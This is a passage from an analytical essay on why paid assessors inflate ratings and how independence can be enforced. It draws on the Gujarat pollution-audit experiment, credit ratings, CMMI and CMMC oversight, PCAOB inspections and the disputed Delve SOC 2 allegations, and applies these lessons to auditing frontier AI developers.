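Here B is the business the assessor would lose by honestly failing the client, p is the chance that someone detects the inflated rating, and P is the penalty for being caught.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a client will pay an appraiser $100,000 for its next appraisal and $60,000 for advice in between, but only if the client passes this one. The appraiser would lose $160,000 by failing the client. If the chance of detecting an inflated rating is 5% and the penalty is $1 million in lost earnings, the expected penalty is only $50,000, so the appraiser gains by inflating the rating. To deter the appraiser, the chance of detection would have to rise above 16%, or the penalty above $3.2 million.

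An assessor often stands to gain or lose more than one client's fees, because other companies hear which assessors are lenient. The assessor also saves money by skipping work when the client has already decided what the rating will be. Both make inflating ratings more attractive than the example suggests.

Some evidence from finance suggests that the amount of business at stake affects ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business to lose.

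The inequality treats inflation as a deliberate choice, but it may not be one. Some assessors are honest at their own expense, as Smith was. Others may come to share the client's view without noticing. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. A bigger penalty would do little to deter an auditor who believes their own flattering report.

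If someone other than the client chooses the assessor, an assessor who honestly fails the client no longer loses that client's future business. In the example, B falls from $160,000 to roughly zero, so an expected penalty of $50,000 deters inflation. The client can still offer a bribe. The appraiser in the example would gain from any bribe above $50,000, and a company hoping to win a $10 million contract might well pay that. If an independent team rechecked 20% of appraisals and always caught inflated ones, the bribe would have to exceed $200,000.

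### Shopping for a favourable result

A client that can choose its assessor may get an inflated rating even if every assessor is honest, because assessors make mistakes and differ in their judgement. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a certain company, and their errors are independent. If the company can try three assessors and publish only the best result, its chance of a pass is 49% (1 − 0.8³).

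*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) is a theoretical model of a market in which credit rating agencies can understate risk to win business, companies that issue debt can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition between agencies can make this market work worse, because it gives companies more ratings to choose from. Ratings are also more likely to be inflated in a boom, when more investors take them at face value and an agency is less likely to lose its reputation over an inflated one. The model is not about software, but outsourcing was booming when Koch investigated software ratings.

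Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro suggested that companies should have to pay before they learn the result and that every rating should be published. Both measures are needed because a company that pays in advance can still hide a bad rating, and an agency that gets paid only if the company likes the rating still has a reason to inflate it. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the rating agencies required payment in advance.

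### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a different remedy on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. They stopped factories from choosing their own auditors, changed how the auditors were paid, and measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and boiler smoke.

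The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm had to give up a plant after auditing it for three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings, since plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees.

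The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept the ordinary one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
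- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

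The fourth rule based auditors' pay on accuracy, whether or not the plant passed, so an auditor could earn the top rate for reporting a very dirty plant.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the ordinary system, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

| What the researchers measured | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for particles in smoke that were just within the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
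| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' average error, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, while the back-checks found 59% over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-check readings did not. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, both sets would have shown the cluster. Auditors seem to have made up readings that showed compliance without looking too good.

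The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. The improvement therefore does not seem to have come from more honest auditors joining the scheme. A within-firm comparison of error sizes pointed the same way but was less certain (p = 0.12).

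### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been due to chance.

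The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator punished the worst violations more severely. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on cleanup, even with an honest auditor.

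The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had long records of violations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which makes the effect on air seem more certain than it was.

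### Why the parts cannot be separated

The experiment tested the four changes together because there were too few plants to test each one separately. The results therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that some of the parts would have little effect on their own. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, whatever the back-checks found. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the money and go on inventing readings. And an auditor assigned at random but paid less than the work costs would still have a reason to skip the measurements.

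The study provides some evidence about the separate effects. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, with no such jump under the ordinary system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. There was also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

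Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the more honest reporting. Firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they visited, but they reported more honestly at only some plants.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, but they call the estimate tentative. They also warn that the effects could fade after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

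Gujarat reformed its system in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can decide who audits a particular plant. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also reports random allocation and a predetermined fee. A company can therefore pay for its own audit without having much power over the auditor, as long as it cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

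### The allegations against Delve

A dispute in 2026 concerned Delve, an American startup accused of preparing its clients for security audits and also writing the auditors' conclusions. Delve, once valued at about $300 million, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, which customers often ask for before they trust a supplier with their data. The accounting firm that writes the report has to reach its own conclusions, so whoever set up the supplier's security controls cannot also vouch for them.

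*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous article published on 18 March 2026, accuses the company Delve of faking this process. The writer claims to work for one of Delve's customers and to have investigated with people at others, after someone emailed several hundred customers about a leak of audit reports. The article alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, that audit firms approved them without a real examination, and that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to Analytics Drift, the core allegation was that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the same grammatical errors.

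Delve disputes the allegations. It says that it is an automation platform and that independent auditors issue the final reports. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain much of the similarity, since SOC 2 reports contain standard language and customers using the same software may well have similar controls. They would explain less if auditors had described their own findings in the same words for hundreds of companies.

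Delve said in a statement on 4 April that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier, according to Infinity Compliance. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, asked it to leave its startup programme. Y Combinator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust, but the allegations were still contested, according to Hills. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed. Its title presents the accusations as fact, but they remain unproven, and neither a lawsuit nor an investor's decision to cut ties shows that they are true.

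If the allegations are true, Delve had much the same power over auditors as the Chinese consultancies Frank Koch described. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms. Either firm would risk losing hundreds of clients by failing one. In the inequality, B would be the value of all the work Delve could send elsewhere.

DeepDelver also reports that Delve lowered its offer for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included, when the customer seemed ready to go to a competitor. In Gujarat, prices below the cost of the work were a sign that auditors were not doing it. A low price is weaker evidence here, because software can reduce the cost of an audit and a well-funded startup may sell at a loss to win customers.

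### A few AI developers and many reasons to please them

An auditor of frontier AI developers has very few potential clients. Brundage and colleagues say that audit firms should avoid depending heavily on any one client, and note that other professions often set the threshold at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord and earned the same from each, each would provide about 17% of its income, which exceeds both thresholds. To reduce each company's share to 10%, the auditor would have to earn 40% of its income from other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also serve smaller AI companies.

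In accounting, a few large firms audit many clients, so each firm has a reputation to protect and can afford to lose a client. Duflo and colleagues accept that such a concentrated market gives auditors better incentives, but add that in the United States it has not kept quality reliably high without a regulator. In frontier AI, the clients are also few, and losing one could mean losing a sixth of the market.

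Brundage and colleagues point out that even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose it access to the next model. The evaluator needs that access to do its research, attract donors and keep its staff. In the inequality, B is then the value of future access, which may be worth more to a small research group than any fee.

Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove this pressure only if developers also had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned. Gujarat had strong penalties for plants that failed to submit an audit, including closure and disconnection from water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the study submitted none in a given year. Some had a good reason, such as having closed or changed their products. But Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants under the ordinary system were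 avoiding audits. If audits are voluntary, the AI developers with the most to hide can be expected to avoid them too.

Many AI experts own shares in developers, which creates another conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor holds $500,000 of shares in the company under audit and expects a bad report to reduce their value by 10%. The auditor would expect to lose $50,000 by honestly reporting bad findings, even if a regulator had assigned the audit and a public fund had paid for it.

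Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. They accept that a complete ban on shareholding could leave too few experts, because former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly and anyone with an index fund may own a little of a listed developer. They suggest that people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor from outside. The lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor did all the work, so they also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

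A promise of future employment can create the same conflict of interest as owning shares, and is harder to disclose because it may not be in writing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. This is a real drawback in a small field. They estimate that specialised evaluation groups and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety.

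### Insurers, levies and regulators

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the developer, but they do not recommend a particular one because evidence is so limited. They wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, however, each developer hires its own auditor by 31 December.

Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. An insurer could choose the auditor and raise the developer's premium after a bad report. This works only for harms that the insurer has to pay for. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that has excluded a risk has little reason to pay anyone to examine it. Policies also cap how much the insurer pays. With a cap of $500 million, for example, an insurer would bear only 1%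 of a $50 billion loss. Insurers are therefore better suited to paying for audits of ordinary failures and data theft than for audits of catastrophic risks.

**A levy** on all frontier developers would stop an auditor's fee from depending on a particular client. The levy need not be large. At $5 million a year each, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect for the more demanding audits, auditing six developers would cost $30 million a year, compared with the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding of £66 million. But if an industry body run by the developers spent the money, auditors would still have to please the developers as a group. It would matter a great deal who sat on the body's board and whether the body could drop an auditor after a critical report.

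**Regulators** could pay auditors from a fund and assign them to developers, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would give developers the least influence over their auditors, but it would expose auditors to political pressure. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may not welcome a finding that the leading company should slow down. Regulators also have to act on the audits. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator barely reviewed them because it did not trust them, and the plants that later reduced their pollution were mostly those facing serious penalties.

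Large business customers, such as hospitals and banks, could also pay for audits of the AI systems they use, because an unreliable product would harm them directly. They would have less reason to pay for audits of models that a developer uses only internally, although those models may be the most dangerous.

Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could measure the same pollutants in the same way. Few AI auditors are interchangeable, and one chosen at random might know little about biological weapons or own shares in the developer. An auditor also needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. An outside body could therefore assign a qualified auditor to each developer for several years. It could also pay a bonus for accuracy where a second team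 can repeat the work, as with tests of a model's hacking ability. Judgements about whether managers take safety seriously would be much harder to score.

Developers that hire their own auditors this December could still give up some of their influence. They could fix the fee in advance, agree to a term of several years that they cannot end early, and publish the auditor's name on signing. Announcing and explaining every change of auditor would also make it harder for them to shop around in private. A non-renewable term would go further, because the auditor could not lose the next contract by being honest. But it would not be enough by itself. Audit firms in Gujarat had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports, because other plants also wanted lenient auditors.

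## Who checks the assessors

Assessors have one less reason to be lenient when clients can't choose them, but careless or dishonest work can still go unnoticed unless somebody checks it. For software process ratings, that job fell to the SEI, which saw itself as a research organisation and did not want to be a regulator.

### One revocation among 220 appraisers

Hayes would acknowledge to Koch only one lead appraiser, of the SEI's 220 or so, who had recently lost authorisation. That appraiser had improperly awarded a company level 4. Longtime appraisers told Koch that the SEI had always reserved the right to remove people who cheated or did poor work, but had rarely used it in the early years.

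One revocation is a poor guide to how many appraisers cheated, because the SEI had limited means of finding out. It did not monitor the levels companies claimed. Douglass, its business development director, was sure that some firms advertising level 5 had never submitted an appraisal record.

The SEI also refused to name appraisers it had disciplined, so a buyer could not find out whether the SEI had since removed the appraiser who signed a supplier's rating. Under ISO 9000, by contrast, the American National Standards Institute reassessed its appraisers every year. Humphrey objected that such a governing body "wouldn't excuse anyone from doing their homework."

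Buyers do need to check suppliers themselves, since even an honest rating does not show whether a supplier will put good people on a project. But checking the appraiser's record is part of that work, and buyers could not do it while the SEI kept the record secret.

### Deadlines, certificates and visits

The SEI did more checking under CMMI. It began reviewing every appraisal record for irregularities and worked with lead appraisers on a code of ethics. *Appraisal Program Quality Report* (Hayes, 2007) describes the timetable. A lead appraiser had to register an appraisal at least 30 days before the on-site phase and submit the complete record within 30 days after it. The SEI then had 30 days to pass the record or send the lead appraiser a question. Registering in advance made it harder to invent an appraisal afterwards and gave the SEI time to send an observer.

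Lead appraisers needed a further certification to award levels 4 and 5. They also had to record each process that the company controlled statistically, the part of the model it belonged to and the business goal it served. The SEI wanted to stop companies from earning a high rating by applying statistics to something trivial. Many of these records fell short. Some listed measurements without mentioning a goal or a process, and others buried the required details in unrelated material.

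The SEI had also been auditing some appraisals in person, mainly to coach the lead appraiser. Hayes found visits after an appraisal "very challenging", presumably because the interviews were over and the team had gone home. The SEI therefore planned to audit appraisals in person while they were under way, choosing some at random and others because of concerns. It was hiring senior staff to do this.

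Conflicts of interest were harder to settle. Anyone who had written a company's process was barred from appraising it, but in 2007 the SEI was still working out how much coaching or training a lead appraiser could give a client before an appraisal.

Hayes gave no figures for how many records the SEI had returned or rejected, or how many appraisals it had audited. The controls were clearly stricter than in 2004, but nobody outside the SEI could tell how much bad work they caught.

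### The CMMI Institute's audits

The CMMI Institute still audits appraisals and may select them at random. It aims to audit as many as possible at every level, especially levels 4 and 5. It also opens audits in response to complaints about quality or ethics. An auditor may watch part of the appraisal, read the company's documents or interview the people who took part.

Since November 2024, all audits have been virtual unless the institute agrees otherwise. Because most appraised units are in China, this saves a lot of travel and probably allows more audits. But an auditor on a video call sees only what someone points the camera at. The institute can ask lead appraisers for their firm's contract with the client, and for a passport, airline ticket or hotel bill to prove that they travelled to the appraisal.

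The institute can reject an appraisal if the lead appraiser fails to cooperate or has broken the rules. If it opened the audit over a quality or ethics concern, it may also delay other appraisals by the same lead appraiser and the same firm. This could be a strong deterrent, because the firm's other clients would have to wait for their ratings.

The policy's stated goal for audits is mentoring and improving appraisals, whereas Hayes had said in 2007 that the new audits were not meant for mentoring as such. The institute uses webinars and conferences to share what it learns, without naming the companies or appraisers. The anonymity probably makes people more willing to discuss their mistakes, but a buyer cannot find out who made them.

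The institute does not appear to publish how many appraisals it audits or rejects, or how many lead appraisers it suspends. There were 5,120 appraisals in 2025, so 50 audits would cover about 1% of them and 500 about 10%. The difference matters because whether an appraiser gains by inflating a rating depends largely on the chance of being caught.

The institute also earns money from the appraisal business, because companies that want a rating buy access to the model from it. One stated purpose of its audits is to strengthen confidence in the CMMI brand. It therefore has a reason to remove bad appraisers, since their work could make the ratings worthless, but also a reason to do so quietly.

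### Assessors approved by email address

The US Defense Department now runs a certification scheme with more layers of oversight, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It is separate from CMMI, despite the similar name, and covers how well contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. At level 2, a contractor has to meet 110 security requirements. If the information is defence-related, a private assessment firm has to check the contractor every three years.

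A non-profit called the Cyber AB authorises the assessment firms. Each firm must meet 12 conditions, including background checks, insurance, a signed code of conduct and qualified staff. Government assessors also give the firm the same level 2 assessment that it will later give to contractors.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed the files of 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct for two of them, and for four it had not verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified.

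For all 11 firms, the Cyber AB had failed to check properly that the required staff worked there. When a firm said that its lead assessor or quality controller was an employee, the Cyber AB asked for that person's business email address and accepted it if it followed the firm's usual pattern. A former employee whose account was still open would have passed this check.

The Cyber AB's chief executive said that the missing documents might have been lost when it moved to a new computer system. The organisation had not strictly enforced the certification requirement for quality-control staff because it did not think they needed technical skills. Defense Department officials had told the Cyber AB about that requirement, but never in writing.

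The watchdog's staff also observed government assessors at three candidate firms, and disagreed with them about two. The dispute was over one requirement, to disable inactive user and group accounts after a set period. One firm, which had two employees, had not set a period. The other had no rule for group accounts. A candidate fails if it misses any of the 110 requirements, so the watchdog concluded that both should have failed. The agency that employs the assessors agreed about the first firm but not the second, saying that the second firm's system did not allow group accounts. The agency agreed to review 25% of the assessments of candidate firms from the previous two years.

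None of this shows that an unqualified firm assessed a contractor, and the 11 firms were not a random sample. Officials said that every firm would need a new authorisation before starting work under the final version of the scheme. But the DoD Inspector General found that the department had no process of its own for checking the Cyber AB's decisions. The department planned to rely on the Cyber AB meeting an international standard for accreditation bodies, but the contract did not require this until December 2026 at the earliest. When the audit was published, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved.

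The department pays the Cyber AB nothing under their contract, and assessment firms pay it fees for their authorisation. This gives the Cyber AB a financial reason to authorise more firms, much as an appraiser has a reason to please a client.

Demand for assessors adds to the pressure. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, of whom 290 could lead an assessment. The department relies on about 200,000 companies. If a tenth of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each lead assessor would have to complete about 23 a year. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would cope with a shortage of assessors. The department could waive the requirement for some contracts, but frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

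ISACA, which owns the CMMI Institute, has taken over responsibility for training and certifying individual CMMC assessors from a subsidiary of the Cyber AB. It therefore has a role in both schemes, although CMMC assessors work under federal rules and government auditors can publish their findings.

A contractor also faces a legal risk that a software supplier does not face when it exaggerates its level to a private buyer. Shaw (2026) warns in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* that misrepresenting a CMMC certification could lead to a False Claims Act case, with triple damages and whistleblower lawsuits. An employee who knows the evidence was fake may therefore have a reason to come forward even if the assessor noticed nothing.

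### Inspecting the financial auditors

Financial auditing has a much longer record of outside checks. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects audit firms with at least 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. By law, it must publish a report on each inspection.

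PCAOB inspectors choose most of the audits they examine for their apparent risk, and some at random. They mainly count audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
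| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB put the rate at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 for all the firms it inspected. Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

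Inspectors look for risky audits, so the average audit is probably better than these percentages suggest. The PCAOB (2026) also points out in its report on Deloitte that a faulty audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Even so, inspectors found serious gaps in about a quarter of the audits they examined at the four biggest firms in 2023, two decades after Enron. Nobody has published a comparable count for software appraisals, so the absence of reported failures there is not evidence that appraisers did better.

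### A suspicious improvement

The combined rate for the Big Four (the first four firms in the table) fell from 20% to 8% in one year. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, attributes the falling rates to "meaningful progress". Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%. If nothing had changed, a fall as large as the actual one would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. That calculation is rough because the inspectors did not choose the audits at random, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

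Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the latest ones were dated from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. The PCAOB published a study explaining the previous improvement, but not this one.

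Kramer admits that this is speculation. The firms' rates had been falling before the SEC replaced most of the board, and BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, so some of the progress is probably real. It is very hard for outsiders to work out how much of it is real, because the law keeps the exchanges between inspectors and firms confidential. Kramer suggests that a company's audit committee ask its auditor which findings appeared in the draft report but not in the final one, a question the PCAOB allows firms to answer.

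The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors* (2026). Someone with that background knows how auditors work and where they cut corners. Kramer wants confirmation that officials who came from the firm took no part in decisions about its report, but offers no evidence that they did.

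### A weaker regulator

The House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but the Senate dropped the provision. For 2026, the board cut its budget by 9% to $362.1 million, roughly halved its members' pay and planned a smaller workforce (Bloomberg Government, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). It has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

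Enforcement has also declined. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that financial penalties fell by about half, to $17.6 million.

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus more on each firm's system of quality control and less on individual audits. In a speech quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, Logothetis argued that inspectors now judge a whole firm from a limited sample of audits and do little direct testing of the quality control system behind them. This criticism is reasonable, and the Defense Department could have made it about appraisals based on four projects.

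But checking only the system is risky, since software contractors with an approved process did not always use it. Another PCAOB speech, *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, supports more attention to quality control but cautions against entirely giving up the present reviews, which may have done more than anything else to improve audits. Meanwhile, the board has proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If both changes went ahead, inspectors would depend more on the firms' quality systems, and those systems would get one fewer outside check.

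### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for frontier AI, an "auditor of auditors". This non-profit would write standards, accredit auditors, examine their work and withdraw accreditation from those who audit badly. The government would have the final say on its standards. Brundage and colleagues hope that a private body could keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and that government approval would give it authority.

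The PCAOB's recent troubles suggest two additions to this plan. If the body that checks the auditors needs a politician to approve its budget every year, it can be weakened without a change in the law, so it would be safer to fix its funding for several years. The body could also publish the number of findings it dropped or softened after an auditor objected, with reasons. This need not reveal developers' secrets, and it would let outsiders see whether results suddenly improved because the auditors did better work or because the body became more lenient.

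Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. These studies could start much sooner. If AI companies funded them, the problem of the auditee paying would return, so philanthropists and insurers would be better sources of money.

### Accreditation and the AEF-1 standard

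AI auditing has little existing oversight of assessors to build on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and reports the case for turning it into a profession. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. For example, a team could qualify to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but not to lead the audit of a whole company.

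Accreditation takes time to set up. The Defense Department signed its contract with the Cyber AB in November 2020, and CMMC requirements began to enter defence contracts five years later, in November 2025. The companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire their auditors by the end of this month. Most of those auditors will have finished at least one audit before anyone can accredit them, so an accrediting body should review their completed audits as well as their qualifications.

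CMMC requires an assessment firm to pass the assessment it gives, and this rule is worth copying for AI auditors. An auditor with white-box access may handle a model's weights or details of a developer's defences, and a thief could steal them from the auditor instead of the developer. An accrediting body should therefore test the auditor's own security. It should also require auditors to report changes in their staff or ownership promptly. The DoD Inspector General pointed out that a CMMC assessment firm could lose its certified staff or come under foreign ownership in the three years between its own assessments.

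AEF-1, the draft standard for evaluators' contracts, requires disclosure of conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result, so a developer could not make the fee conditional on its model passing. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

Governments are also working on common practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, has published a best-practice document on outside evaluators. Guidance and contract standards give a reviewer something to check against, but they only help if somebody does the checking, as the Cyber AB's missing codes of conduct show.

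### Back-checks when few people are qualified

Accreditation shows that an auditor can do the work, but checking whether they did it properly requires something like the back-checks in Gujarat. The small number of AI experts makes this awkward, even though back-checks would need few of them. If six developers each had an audit that occupied ten people for a year, and a second team repeated 20% of the work, that team would need 12 people, out of a field of a few hundred.

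Finding 12 independent people is harder. The second team may compete with the auditor for clients, or hope to work for it. It may also expect the auditor to check its own work next year, which would give both sides a reason to be lenient. Government institutes could do some of the back-checks, since they don't sell audits, but they are open to political pressure. A foreign institute would have less reason to protect the company, but export controls and secrecy might keep it from seeing the evidence.

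A failure rate like the PCAOB's would also mean little with so few AI audits. The PCAOB examined 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025. If there are only six AI audits in a year, a single bad one produces a failure rate of 17%. Publishing a short account of what the second team repeated in each audit and where it disagreed would be more useful.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model's answers vary from run to run, so even honest teams will disagree somewhat. Suppose an auditor reports that a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts at a dangerous task, and a second team finds 38 in 100. With samples of that size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 attempts each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so an eight-point gap would need another explanation.

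The two teams also have to test the same thing, so the developer would need to keep the audited version of the model, with its settings and safeguards, until the back-check was over. The auditor would need to keep its questions, its code and the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever possible, which would make a second run much cheaper.

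Judgements about how a company is managed cannot be rerun in this way, but a reviewer could read the auditor's interview notes and documents and reach a conclusion before seeing the auditor's. If the two conclusions differed widely, the reviewer could interview some of the same staff. The developer would have to agree to this in the original contract, because a confidentiality agreement may otherwise prevent the auditor from showing the notes to the reviewer.

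## What buyers are told and how they use a single number

Even an honest, well-checked appraisal helps buyers only if they learn its findings. Appraisal teams wrote up strengths and weaknesses in many areas of a company's work, but most customers saw only the maturity level.

### What the digit leaves out

Few full appraisal reports are public. One public example, the 2011 appraisal of Deloitte's case management project for the California courts, covers 17 process areas. For each, Integrated System Diagnostics described what the project did, where it fell short and how much risk this posed to later work. It also ranked the four areas that most needed attention.

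| Area of work | What the appraisers found | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Managing requirements | No weaknesses | None |
| Choosing between technical solutions | Good, thorough use of a formal method, which managers did not monitor | None |
| Measurement | Little evidence of even basic measurement | 1 |
| Company-wide process data | A central store too weak to help this project | 2 |
| Managing the project with data | Managers reacted to problems instead of anticipating them | 3 |
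| Quality assurance | Too few staff to check whether people followed the process | 4 |

With this profile, the courts could worry less about whether Deloitte was keeping track of their requirements and more about whether its managers would notice a slipping schedule. They could not have learned this from the maturity level, since a supplier that misses level 3 only because of its training records gets the same level 2 as one that manages risks badly and tests its software carelessly.

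Private customers usually got much less. Lead appraisers had to write a final findings report, but in 2004 no rule governed its content or format. One appraiser told Koch that companies asked for the detailed findings to be condensed into slides, which the appraiser called "fluffernutters that can gloss over important details." Companies showed the slides to their executives and to any customer who knew to ask.

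Companies have a motive to keep a frank list of their faults from buyers, because it could lose them a sale. In more recent guidance, ISACA still complains of "gratuitous Strengths", where appraisers praise companies merely for doing what the model requires.

### Claims that nobody checked

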